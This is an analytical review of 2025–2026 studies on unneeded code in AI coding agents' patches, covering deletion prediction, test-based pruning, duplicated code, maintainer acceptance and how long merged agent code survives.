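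GPT-4o caught only 2.6% of the deleted methods, even though its accuracy of 83.6% implies that it predicted deletion about ten times as often as deletion occurred. Out of 10,000 methods, about 150 would be deleted, and GPT-4o would miss about 146 of them. An accuracy of 83.6% means 1,640 mistakes, so the other 1,494 must be surviving methods that it flagged as deleted. It therefore flagged about 15% of all methods. Flagging that many at random would catch about 23 deletions, while GPT-4o would catch about four. Watanabe and colleagues attribute the low recall to a tendency to answer "survived", the more common outcome, but that tendency can't explain a result so far below chance.

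The AUC doesn't match either. When a model gives only yes-or-no answers, its AUC follows directly from two rates:

**AUC = (1 + share of deletions flagged − share of survivors flagged) / 2**

With 2.6% of deletions and 15.2% of survivors flagged, the AUC is 0.44, not the 0.621 in the paper.

Reversed labels may have contributed to the mismatch. The prompt told GPT-4o to answer 0 for deleted and 1 for survived, while scoring programs usually treat 1 as the outcome of interest. *Robust assignment of cancer subtypes from expression data* explains, in a medical setting, that reversing the direction of a score changes the AUC to 1 minus its old value. Here that would give 0.56, not 0.621, and would mean GPT-4o had predicted deletion for about 85% of the methods. The researchers may instead have calculated the AUC from something other than the yes-or-no answers, such as the model's confidence in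 them. Taking a separate median for each measure could add small mismatches, but probably not one this large.

The random baseline's results also seem inconsistent with its description. According to the paper, it assigned labels in proportion to their share of the dataset. At the natural rate, that would flag only about 1.5% of methods and label about 97% of them all correctly. Its accuracy of 49.8% and recall of 47.5% look like the results of a coin toss, which would fit the balanced training data. This doesn't affect the random forest's own results.

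### Tidy code can still be unnecessary

*What to Cut?* shows one deleted method that the random forest flagged for deletion but GPT-4o did not. The eight-line method, `transform_container_instances`, takes a list of records and a region. It copies each record, converts its registration date to a different format, adds the region, and returns the new list.

Somebody deleted the method even though GPT-4o's assessment of it was favorable. The assessment correctly listed three strengths: the method states what type of data it expects, has clear names, and works on copies so that it doesn't alter the original records. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that language models confuse the quality of code with whether the system needs it.

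The distinction is a good one, but one example isn't enough to tell how often models make this mistake. Whether a project needs `transform_container_instances` depends on things outside the method's eight lines, such as whether another function already does the same conversion. GPT-4o was given only the method, so it couldn't check. A human reviewer with the same eight lines would also have had to guess.

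The random forest had no more information about the project than GPT-4o did. It correctly predicted that this method would be deleted, but it also flagged about a quarter of the methods that were kept, so one correct prediction is weak evidence that it detected anything GPT-4o had missed.

Clean-looking code can also be hard to maintain. *SWE-CI* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents maintain software, compared model-written and human solutions to problems the models had solved. The models did well on surface style but worse on a measure of maintainability. A reviewer who assumes a neatly formatted method belongs in the project could easily make the same mistake as GPT-4o.

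### Newer predictors

Nobody appears to have published a newer model that predicts which methods will be deleted before merge. The closest work from 2026 either predicts something broader or uses agents to find code that can be removed.

*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) predicted whether whole pull requests in AIDev would merge. The models used only information available when a pull request was opened, such as description length, change size and project popularity, and excluded comments, test results and later commits. The best models had an F1 score above 0.95. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and it is high only when both are high.

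That is far above the random forest's F1 of 0.092, but the comparison is unfair because most pull requests merge and very few methods are deleted. At AIDev's merge rate of 76.8% for agents, a rule that always predicts a merge has an F1 of 0.87. Pansuriya and colleagues also split their data for cross-validation so that each part had a similar mix of outcomes, but they did not keep each project's pull requests in a single part. The features include each project's numbers of stars and forks (copies of the project), which together nearly identify it, so the models could have learned how often particular projects merge pull requests. Predictions of review effort, measured by comments and time to merge, were much weaker. Pansuriya and colleagues recommend using such models only to advise maintainers.

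*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) tested 17 recent models by having each one justify every block of code in its finished patch and drop any block it couldn't justify. The patches solved tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real Python problems. Tests and behavioural checks had classified 65.7% of the dropped blocks as unneeded. The models dropped 35.5% of all the blocks classified as unneeded.

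The precision of 65.7% is hard to compare with 4.9% because unneeded code was far more common in this study. The counts imply that about one block in six was unneeded, compared with one deletion in 66 methods. If the models caught the same share of deletions and raised false alarms at the same rate among the 10,000 methods above, they would flag about 420, of which 53 would be real deletions, giving a precision of about 13%. The random forest might do about as well with a stricter cut-off, so it isn't clear that the newer approach is better at this task.

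The two studies also have different targets, since passing a test without a block of code isn't the same as a maintainer deciding to remove it. Goel and colleagues say that they still need human labels to find out whether reviewers would remove the blocks they classified as unneeded. (Removing code automatically and rerunning the tests is another option, but that finds unneeded code rather than predicting what reviewers will do.)

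They tested how well a block's size predicted that it lay outside every function the human developer had changed, which is a rough sign that the developer wouldn't have written it. The AUC was 0.478, no better than guessing, whereas size was among the strongest signals in the random forest. The random forest predicted a different outcome, and for methods rather than blocks, but the contrast fits the suspicion that long methods are more a sign of pull requests that get revised than of code that nobody needs.

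Information about the project seems to help more. In *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 387 real cases in which developers had removed logging code, which records what a program is doing. The agents nearly always returned valid code, but only 11.1% to 19.6% of their answers matched the developers' removals and left unrelated code alone. Giving the agents the commit message and the developers' discussion raised that share by about 9 to 11 percentage points, more than any other change did, partly because a commit message can reveal the answer.

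The code alone wasn't enough partly because few of the reasons for removing a line would be visible in the line itself. Yuan and colleagues classified 735 removals and found that 30.9% were part of a simplification or refactoring, 17.4% followed a change in product requirements, and 12.2% came from a new way of handling errors. Only 8.0% were mainly meant to reduce noise or duplication. The removals were mostly ordinary changes to existing software rather than revisions of agent pull requests, so the percentages may not carry over.

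A model that knows which code to delete may still make the deletion incorrectly. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 200 tasks built from real commits that only deleted code. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 79% of the tasks, and the weakest completed 18%. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed 19.5% of the tasks when given the exact lines to remove, mostly because it deleted too much or added new code. These models were strong in mid-2026, but newer ones have since appeared. The paper also cites *What to Cut?* as evidence that reviewers "routinely delete generated methods", but a deletion rate of 2.6% seems too low to call routine.

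A better predictor would probably need to look at the rest of the project. Watanabe and colleagues plan to add features that compare a new method with existing ones, to catch duplicates like the redundant check in the tide-gauge example. In *Is Static Analysis Able to Identify Unnecessary Source Code?* (2020), Haas, Niedermayr and colleagues looked for unnecessary code using its stability (how rarely it changes) and its centrality (how closely other code is connected to it). A newly written method has no history, so stability can't help predict its deletion, but centrality could, since when a pull request opens, a program can check whether anything calls the new method.

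More features won't fix unreliable labels, however. Rahman and colleagues tried to forecast which agent code people would modify after the merge, but their *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* leaves forecasting out because it needs a separate study of how the labels change with the code-tracking method. Predicting deletion before merge has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A model would have fewer than 200 individual deletions to learn from, so if ActRef mistook a few dozen moved methods for deletions, what the model learns would change noticeably.

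## How much of the code that agents submit is unneeded?

Goel and colleagues found that about 11% of the code blocks in the average agent patch, across 18 recent models, are unneeded, meaning that the task's tests still pass without them. For the average developer's patch, the figure is about 14%. This method can detect unneeded code that nobody questioned, whereas deletions during review show only what somebody noticed and chose to remove. The evidence comes from benchmark tasks rather than pull requests, but it is much more recent than the deletion count.

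### Reverting one block at a time

Goel and colleagues used 7,660 successful runs of GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that developers run from the command line. A run was successful if its final patch passed the task's tests. Of these runs, 6,728 solved tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 Python problems, and 932 solved tasks from DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. The analysis had four steps:

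1. Replay the agent's recorded edits on the original files, noting which step wrote each line. On SWE-bench Verified, the researchers dropped the 3.3% of runs where the result didn't match the submitted patch exactly.
2. Split the patch into blocks. A block is a group of neighbouring changed lines in one file. A new file counts as one block, however long it is.
3. Revert one block, leave the others in place and rerun the task's tests.
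4. If the tests fail, the block is needed. If they pass, it is unneeded. Either way, restore the block and go on to the next.

The result for each patch is a share, which Goel and colleagues call necessity precision:

**necessity = needed blocks / all blocks**

The main results cover only code blocks. They exclude tests because SWE-bench resets the test files before grading, so removing a test that the agent wrote can't change the outcome. They also exclude documentation, settings, comments and formatting.

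In an invented example, a tide gauge library crashes when it exports a record with gaps. An agent submits a fix with five blocks of code. The task's tests check only that a missing height is exported as an empty cell.

| Block | Tests after reverting it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. `to_csv` writes an empty cell for a missing height | fail | needed |
| 2. A new constant, `EMPTY_CELL`, which block 1 uses | fail | needed |
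| 3. `to_csv` also writes an empty cell for a missing time | pass | unneeded |
| 4. `load_station` returns an empty list if the file doesn't exist, instead of raising an error | pass | unneeded |
| 5. `to_csv` repeats a check that `load_station` already makes | pass | unneeded |

The necessity of this patch is 2/5, or 0.4. Block 3 is a doubtful case because a missing time is much the same bug as a missing height, but the tests don't cover it.

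The 11% is an average over patches, so it is lower than the share of all blocks that are unneeded. More than half of the agents' patches had only one code block, and such a patch always has a necessity of 1 because reverting that block undoes the whole fix. Suppose an agent submits the five-block patch and a one-block patch. The average necessity is (0.4 + 1) / 2, or 0.7, which suggests that 30% of the code is unneeded, but three of the six blocks, or 50%, are unneeded.

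In total, 3,987 of the agents' 15,191 code blocks (26%) were unneeded, compared with 434 of the developers' 1,317 (33%). For a reviewer of a patch with several blocks, about a quarter is therefore a better guide than 11%.

### Most of the extra length is tests

Researchers often treat the length of agent patches as a sign of waste. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that agent patches are consistently longer than the developers' reference patches, and warn that they can be bloated and hard to verify. Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) compared 28 repair systems on SWE-bench Verified in *Refine After Generation*. In the median system, successful patches changed 121.78% more lines than the developers' patches.

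Goel and colleagues found a similar gap, with the median model changing 2.33 times as many lines as the developer. However, this ratio counts the agents' tests but not the developers' tests, which SWE-bench stores separately. Outside test files, the ratio falls to 1.09. For code blocks alone it is 0.86, so the median model changed slightly less code than the developers did.

Goel and colleagues also classified the agents' extra edits, which they define as all edits to test files plus every other unneeded block. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of the extra edits were tests, 21% code, 13% documentation, and 5% comments or formatting. On DeepSWE, where the tasks are new features and a patch has about six times as many blocks, 58% were code and 26% were tests.

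Many of the tests were useful. The researchers planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code, and the agents' new tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the task's own tests. The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the task's tests missed. A maintainer would probably want to keep many of them, so the length of a patch is a poor measure of how much of it is unneeded.

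### Why the comparison with developers reverses

Measured by average necessity, agents write no more unneeded code than developers do, and on SWE-bench Verified they write slightly less. Average necessity on SWE-bench Verified was 0.887 for agents and 0.864 for developers. On DeepSWE, it was 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers.

The tests miss cases like block 3, so Goel and colleagues added a stricter check before accepting that a block was unneeded. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote short scripts that called the changed code and printed the results. The researchers ran each script on the agent's full patch, on the patch without the block, and on the developer's version. If removing the block changed the results, and the developer's version gave the same results as the full patch, they counted the block as needed.

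If the developer's fix in the example also handled missing times but still raised an error for a missing file, block 3 would become needed, blocks 4 and 5 would remain unneeded, and necessity would rise from 0.4 to 0.6.

The stricter check raised both averages, but it raised the developers' much more:

| What counts as needed | Agents | Developers | Agents minus developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests fail without the block | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 points |
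| Tests fail, or the block changes behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 points |
| Tests fail, or the block changes behaviour in any way | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 points |

The comparison reverses because both patches are measured against the developer's. Any developer's block that changes behaviour therefore counts as needed, while an agent's block counts only if the developer made the same choice. For example, an agent's code for handling an extra case counts as unneeded unless the developer handled that case too. The check reclassified 84% of the developers' unneeded blocks as needed, compared with 35% of the agents'.

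The stricter check is therefore good for finding code that the tests overlooked, but it gives a biased comparison between agents and developers. The first and third rows of the table don't have this bias, and agents are slightly ahead in both. The two groups probably write about the same amount of unneeded code.

What the agents' unneeded code does matters more to a reviewer than the small difference in quantity. The scripts covered 3,559 unneeded blocks:

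| Result of removing the block | Share |
|---|---|
| Behaviour changes, and the developer's version behaves like the full patch | 35.5% |
| Behaviour changes, and the developer's version behaves like the patch without the block | 44.6% |
| Behaviour changes, but the comparison with the developer's version is mixed or matches neither | 8.5% |
| No change found | 11.5% |

So 89% of the blocks had an effect. Many raised or suppressed an error for unusual inputs, as block 4 does. A reviewer can't safely skip such code, because it can introduce behaviour that nobody requested.

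### Unneeded code is not always excess

Goel and colleagues treat the share of unneeded blocks as an upper bound on the true excess, because tests rarely cover everything a project wants. The developers' own patches support this, since a third of their blocks were unneeded by the same standard even though real projects had accepted them. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with larger patches, about half of the code in the average developer's patch counted as unneeded, but it probably wasn't all waste.

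The bound isn't strict, though. If an agent adds a pointless feature in two blocks and one calls the other, reverting only the called block breaks the program, so that block counts as needed even though the project could drop both. A block that mixes one essential line with ten pointless ones also counts as needed.

Tests can be too strict as well as too loose. OpenAI warns that tests taken from pull requests are sometimes too strict because their authors wrote them to check one particular change. For example, if a test requires an exact error message, the code that produces it will look needed even if users would accept different wording.

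*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) provides the closest evidence on whether people would agree that such code is excess, though in a simpler setting. The researchers planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible fix. People examined 100 working repairs that were much larger than that fix. In 82.3% of the cases they could decide, the repair contained unnecessary edits. The rest were valid alternative fixes.

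### Where the unneeded code comes from

Agents rarely left unneeded code behind from their experiments, such as a print statement or a guess they did not undo. Of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks on SWE-bench Verified, 83% came from steps in which the agent was writing its fix, 11% from steps in which it was revising the fix, and 3.9% (154 blocks) from debugging steps.

Code that an agent wrote to test a hypothesis was more likely to be unneeded than code from the fix (40% versus 25%), but very little of the hypothesis-testing code remained in the final patches. Most of the unneeded code was already there when the agent's own tests first passed. Stopping the agent at that point would have raised necessity only from 0.700 to 0.710 in the patches it went on editing.

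These shares depend on GPT-6.1 Sol's labels for the steps. A second model agreed with 84.4% of the labels in a sample of 10,000, but no person checked them. The researchers also assigned each block of code to the last step that changed it, so code that began as an experiment counts as part of the fix if the agent later polished it.

The choice of model made a considerable difference. A selection of the 18 models:

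| Author of the patch | Tasks solved, SWE-bench Verified | Necessity, SWE-bench Verified | Necessity, DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0% | 0.946 | 0.798 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.6% | 0.922 | 0.814 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 0.900 | 0.790 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84.4% | 0.889 | 0.749 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.4% | 0.789 | 0.730 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 0.765 | 0.748 |
| Developers | n/a | 0.864 | 0.785 |

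Judged by each task's tests, 11 of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers on SWE-bench Verified. Three left significantly more, all versions of Google's Gemini Flash. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved nearly the same share of tasks, but Claude left 0.34 unneeded blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23.

Models that solved more tasks didn't write less unneeded code. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of tasks a model solved had almost no relation to its necessity (a rank correlation of −0.10, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation). On DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code (−0.59). This may be partly because stronger models solve harder tasks, but the correlation was still −0.52 after adjusting for the tasks each model had solved. A project therefore can't assume that switching to a stronger model will reduce unneeded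 code.

### Removing it automatically

A project that receives a new patch doesn't have a benchmark's hidden tests, so it needs another way to find unneeded blocks. Goel and colleagues compared the self-audit, where a model drops the blocks it can't justify, with test-based pruning, where a program reverts one block at a time and leaves it out if the available tests still pass. The table shows how both methods did under the stricter check.

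| Method | Patches | Unneeded blocks removed (recall) | Removed blocks that were unneeded (precision) | Patches that still solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 6,345 | 35.5% | 65.7% | 98.2% |
| Pruning with the agent's tests | 2,495 | 66.5% | 39.6% | 86.6% |
| Pruning with the agent's and the project's tests | 2,495 | 67.3% | 46.3% | 89.1% |

Pruning finds about twice as much unneeded code as a self-audit, but more than half of what it removes was needed. Most of these mistakes involve behaviour that no available test covers. In the tide gauge example, pruning would delete block 3 unless the agent had written a test with a missing time.

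The 89.1% figure also makes pruning look safer than it is. The program never removes a patch's last code block, so it couldn't change the 1,468 patches that had only one. If all the failures were among the other 1,027, pruning broke about a quarter of the patches it could have changed. That failure rate is far too high for a project to prune patches without a person checking the result.

Combining the methods helps only a little. When Goel and colleagues removed only the blocks that both the self-audit and the pruning had picked, precision was 67.7% and 98.3% of patches still solved the task, but recall fell to 27.1%. Better tests would help more. If pruning used the stricter check to decide which blocks to remove, it could remove nearly all the unneeded ones without breaking any patch, but that check requires the developer's solution.

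It may be easier to have the agent write less in the first place. Zhu and colleagues told models to "keep as much of the original code as possible" when repairing a function. The models' excess edits fell from 0.195 to 0.131 on a scale based on the share of code changed, and the share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. Without the instruction, GPT-5.4 once replaced five lines with 60 to fix a bug that needed a one-line change.

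Luo and colleagues found that similar instructions hardly helped with whole projects, probably because the tasks are too different. The waste in a single function is mostly rewritten code, which the instruction forbids, whereas much of the excess in a whole project is new tests and extra cases that leave the original code intact.

Luo and colleagues instead trained a small model to shorten finished patches. Across four repair systems, it reduced the patches from an average of 242% longer than the developers' own to 4% longer. The number of solved tasks stayed the same or rose by up to 42, while other shortening methods lost 49 to 217 solved tasks. These results are much better than those from pruning with tests. But the training rewards brevity, so the model may also remove tests or extra checks that a maintainer would want to keep.

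### TRIM

Mathai, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *TRIM*, use the history of the agent's work to decide what to try removing. Agents usually edit some code, run the tests, edit again and run them again. TRIM groups together all the edits between two test runs, on the assumption that they belong to the same attempt. After discarding any edits that the agent later undid, it works from large pieces to small ones:

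1. Remove one whole attempt, starting with the latest, and run the tests. If they pass and the patch is shorter, leave the attempt out. Otherwise, put it back. Do the same for each earlier attempt.
2. Group the remaining edits by file and try removing all the edits to one file at a time.
3. Try removing the remaining edits one by one.

The thorough version of TRIM repeats each stage until it can remove nothing more, because removing one edit sometimes makes another removable. The final patch is "one-minimal", meaning that removing any single remaining edit would either make the tests fail or not shorten the patch.

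Mathai and colleagues illustrate this with a memory leak in the Linux kernel. An agent changed 21 lines in one file over three attempts, but only three of those lines were necessary. The first two attempts made one edit each, and the third made three. TRIM removes the first and second attempts but restores the third, because the leak returns without it. Removing all the edits to the file would also remove the fix, so TRIM keeps the three remaining edits and tests them individually. Two can be removed, and the last is identical to the kernel developers' fix. One pass takes seven test runs, whereas the five original edits could be combined in 32 ways.

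Mathai and colleagues tested TRIM on patches from four agent systems that had fixed Linux kernel crashes:

| Method | Share of patch length removed |
|---|---|
| TRIM, whole attempts only | 5.6% to 17.4% |
| TRIM, all three stages | 17.9% to 32.9% |
| Asking a model to shorten the patch (best prompt for each system) | 10.5% to 13.4% |

The paper describes the 17.9% to 32.9% as a reduction in "CodeSlop", its term for removable edits. But these are percentages of the whole patch's length, so they don't show how much of the removable code was left behind. Asking a model to shorten the patches was unreliable. Depending on the system and the prompt, 3.8% to 44.9% of the results were invalid, for example because the bug had returned or the patch had become longer.

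Delta debugging, an older method that searches combinations of changes without using the agent's history, removed nearly as much code as TRIM on one of the systems (31.5% versus 32.9%). But it required about twice as many test runs, and each run on the kernel takes around 30 minutes, so the main benefit of using the history is speed.

On SWE-bench Verified, TRIM shortened patches by 20.0%, counting only files that already existed in the project. It shortened them by 63.5% when all files are counted, and about half of the removed code was temporary scripts for reproducing the bug. After minimization, 327 of 330 patches still solved their tasks, although 237 of those 327 hadn't changed.

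TRIM broke far fewer patches than the pruning by Goel and colleagues, even though both relied on the agent's tests. TRIM used all the tests the agent wrote and ran during the repair, while Goel and colleagues used a single test command from each run. TRIM also removed whole edits, which may have made it less likely to split up code that belongs together. Neither difference has been tested separately, so the reason is uncertain.

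The two papers also differ on where unneeded code comes from. Mathai and colleagues blame leftovers from the agent's search for a solution, while Goel and colleagues traced less than 4% of it to debugging. This is partly because they label the same code differently. If an agent tries a fix, finds that it isn't enough and adds another without undoing the first, Mathai and colleagues call the first fix a leftover of the search, but Goel and colleagues would usually label it as part of the fix because the agent wrote it as a solution.

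The agents differ too. The SWE-bench patches that TRIM shortened came from Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and an agent system that left many temporary files behind. Newer agents seem to clean up such files reliably, so unneeded code in the fix itself is now the bigger problem.

### Duplicated code passes the tests

Reverting blocks can't detect a common kind of waste, code that duplicates what the project already has. Suppose an agent's fix calls a new function it wrote to convert feet to metres, although the library already has one. Reverting the new function breaks the fix, so the function counts as needed. If the project keeps both functions, a developer who later corrects one may forget the other.

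In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026) looked for such duplicates in 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python project in AIDev. They used a language model to turn each function into a list of numbers that represents what it does, then compared every new function with all the existing ones. Each pull request's score was its highest similarity, where 1 means a perfect match. The average score was 0.287 for agents' pull requests and 0.153 for people's.

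That is a large difference, but it comes from a single project. It may also partly reflect how much code each group added, since a pull request with many new functions has more chances of a high score than one with few. Huang and colleagues used PyRef to exclude functions that people had only moved or renamed, but the evaluation of ActRef found that PyRef misses most moved methods. Any moved function it missed would look like a perfect duplicate of the original.

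*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four 2026 models under more controlled conditions. The researchers built 75 chains of five programming tasks in real Python libraries. Each task was easier to solve with existing functions, including some that the agent had written for earlier tasks. They counted an existing function as duplicated if the agent didn't call it but called at least 80% of the other functions that the existing function used.

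After the first task, 13.8% of the chains contained a duplicate. After the fifth, 50.8% did, while the share of tests passed barely changed. Because the count is cumulative, this rise doesn't imply that the agents got worse. If every task had the same 13.8% chance of introducing a duplicate, 1 − 0.862⁵, or 52%, of the chains would have one by the end.

The rate at which the agents reused their own functions fell from 83.9% in the second task to 69.1% in the fifth, which is better evidence of a decline. They had opened nearly all of those functions each time, so they weren't failing to find them. In an experiment with one model, the reuse rate was 67.8% when the model got a short list of the available functions and a suggestion to reuse them. It was only 29.2% when the model got the full source code instead, about the same as when it got nothing. The suggestion may have helped as much as the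 list, since the model didn't get one with the source code. Either way, a project can easily give its agents a list of existing functions and ask them to use it.

### Would a maintainer merge the code?

Passing the tests is also a weak sign that a project would accept a patch. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. They could accept each patch or request changes, and they didn't know whether a person or an AI had written it.

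The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used this rate to adjust for how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers' judgement than under automatic grading.

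The maintainers chose among three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. The quality category covers both verbose code and code that ignores the project's conventions, so the study can't show how many patches were rejected for containing unneeded code. Many of the objections would have applied to code that the fix needed.

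METR made things easier for the agents by removing leftover debugging files before the review and telling the maintainers not to require tests. But the agents had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, as they often can in a real pull request, which made things harder. The five models in the study date from mid-2024 to September 2025, and newer ones may do better. METR says better prompts could probably fix many of the quality problems.

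### Why 11% and 2.6% can't be subtracted

The share of blocks that were unneeded (11%) and the share of methods that people deleted before merge (2.6%) measure different things, so the 8.4-point difference between them does not show how much unneeded code reviewers missed.

Suppose an agent's pull request adds one new file with ten methods and makes one small edit in each of three existing methods. It has ten new methods but only four blocks, since the new file counts as one block. A reviewer deletes one of the new methods, so the deletion rate is 10%. One of the three small edits is also unneeded, which makes 25% of the blocks unneeded. Subtracting 10% from 25% gives 15%, but this isn't a share of the methods or the blocks, because the deleted method was only part of a block and the unneeded edit was to an existing method.

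The two figures also use different standards, since the 11% depends on whether tests pass and the 2.6% on what people decided. A reviewer can delete a method that the tests need because the project no longer wants the feature, or keep an unneeded check because it makes the program safer. The deletion count also includes test functions, which the 11% leaves out. The 2.6% is a share of all methods pooled together, so the most comparable block figure is 26%, not 11%.

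Finally, the code came from different agents doing different work. The deletions happened in merged pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, while most of the models behind the 11% figure are from 2026 and solved benchmark tasks without a reviewer.

A direct comparison would need both measurements on the same pull requests. Researchers could start with the code as first submitted in each pull request, revert one block at a time, rerun the project's tests after each reversion, and check which of the unneeded blocks remained at merge. Nobody appears to have done this.

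## Is agent code removed sooner than human code after it is merged?

Agent code is probably not removed sooner than human code after it is merged. The most careful comparisons find that agent code stays unchanged for about as long as human code in the same projects, or somewhat longer. Pham and Ghaleb found that agent-written functions and classes disappear more often and much sooner than human ones, but their method can't support a firm conclusion. The evidence that agent code needs more bug fixes after the merge is stronger, although that result also depends on how researchers measure it. Most of the figures describe code that agents wrote before August 2025.

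### Functions and classes that disappear

Pham and Ghaleb collected new functions and classes, which they call symbols, from TypeScript, Python and Go code in AIDev, and checked whether a later commit removed them. They also measured how soon a later pull request changed each newly added file.

| | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| New functions and classes | 7,338 | 8,089 |
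| Share later removed | 7.33% | 4.10% |
| Median time to removal | 3 days | 34 days |
| New files | 87,277 | 23,989 |
| Share later changed | 14.36% | 3.36% |
| Median time to change | 0.88 days | 29.2 days |

The researchers searched for the symbols in diffs rather than whole files, using regular expressions, which are text patterns such as "a line that starts with `def`". They don't describe a step like the ActRef check in *What to Cut?*, so their method may count renames and moves as removals.

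The patterns also seem to have missed a lot of code. Pham and Ghaleb found only 7,338 symbols in three languages, while Kan Watanabe and colleagues, working from the same curated subset, found 12,343 new methods in 1,664 merged Python pull requests.

It is also unclear whether the removals came before or after the merge. The definition covers any symbol that one commit introduces and a later commit removes, and both commits can belong to the same pull request. The redundant `check_station` in the tide gauge library could therefore count as removed even though it never reached the main branch. In the paper's own example, one pull request to Microsoft's Azure tools for Python added a function, `send_with_run_in_executor`, and another removed it two days later. But GitHub numbers pull requests in the order they open, and the one that removed the function has the lower number, so work on the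 two probably overlapped.

A bigger problem is that Pham and Ghaleb probably looked for later changes only in the pull requests in their dataset, AIDev. The table's 14.36% and 3.36% are far lower than the figures in *Will It Survive?*, for which Rahman and colleagues searched the projects' own histories. They found that by the end of 2025, later commits had touched 84.2% of the source files in agent pull requests and 88.2% of those in human ones. AIDev covers agent pull requests far more completely than human ones, which are only a sample. A search limited to AIDev would therefore find more removals in projects where agents do a lot of the work.

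The medians are also hard to compare. Codex wrote almost two thirds of the agent pull requests, but OpenAI only released it in mid-May 2025, and the data end in July. If a function merged on 20 July, the data could not include a removal 34 days later. Researchers could find only quick removals in such recent code, which lowers the agent median even if agent code lasts as long as human code.

Pham and Ghaleb suggest that agent symbols disappear sooner because agents do more work on documentation and tests, which change quickly. They didn't test this, and Rahman and colleagues found that lines in test files change later than other lines.

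### How survival analysis works

Researchers can use survival analysis to account for recently merged code, which has had less time to be changed. Medical researchers use these methods when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. For code, survival analysis measures the time from the merge until a later commit changes the code. Code that is still unchanged when the data end is "censored", meaning that it lasted at least that long but its full lifetime is unknown.

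Suppose the tide gauge library merges five new functions on different dates:

| Function | Followed for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 days | changed |
| B | 30 days | unchanged when the data end |
| C | 40 days | changed |
| D | 100 days | unchanged when the data end |
| E | 100 days | unchanged when the data end |

Three of the five are unchanged, so a simple count gives a survival rate of 60%. But B merged late, and it might have changed on day 35. The usual method, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, uses B only for the days when somebody could observe it:

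1. On day 10, one of five functions changes. The estimated survival is 4/5, or 80%.
2. On day 30, B leaves the calculation. The estimate stays at 80%.
3. On day 40, one of the three remaining functions changes. The estimate falls to 80% × 2/3, or 53%.

Researchers usually compare how long agent and human code last with a hazard ratio, which is how likely agent code is to change at any moment, relative to human code. If commits change 100 of every 10,000 previously unchanged human lines on a given day, a hazard ratio of 0.83 means they change 83 of every 10,000 such agent lines. A ratio below 1 means agent code lasts longer, and a ratio above 1 means it changes sooner. The ratio is an average over the whole period, so the ratio for the first week could be different from the ratio for the sixth month.

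### Agent and human lines in the same projects

In the current version of *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects. They observed each line for at least five months, until the end of 2025, and compared agent lines only with human lines in the same project. They treated Devin separately because developers give it whole tasks. They called the other four agents supervised assistants because a developer directs and reviews their work.

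The main analysis weighted every pull request equally, however many lines it had. The table also shows the results when every line is weighted equally, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Hazard ratio compared with human code | All agents | Supervised assistants | Devin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests weighted equally | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93) | 0.76 (0.65 to 0.87) | 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11) |
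| Lines weighted equally | 0.91 (0.69 to 1.20) | 0.80 (0.60 to 1.07) | 1.06 (0.65 to 1.71) |

With pull requests weighted equally, later commits had changed 28.0% of agent lines and 34.5% of human lines by the end of 2025, but Devin's code didn't differ significantly from human code. With lines weighted equally, none of the differences was significant.

Agent lines were changed at about the same rate as human lines in the first 14 days after merge (hazard ratio 1.01 for all agents), then more slowly until day 90 (0.85) and more slowly still afterwards (0.65). In the first two weeks, commits changed 8.3% of the supervised assistants' lines, 12.0% of Devin's and 9.6% of the human ones. Overall, agent lines did not change noticeably faster in this period, as they should have if projects were merging unneeded agent code and clearing it out soon afterwards.

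Part of the later gap in removal rates arises because agents and humans work on different files. Test files contained 35.6% of the supervised assistants' lines and 24.1% of human lines. Adjusting for each file's type and history raised the hazard ratio for all agents from 0.83 to 0.88.

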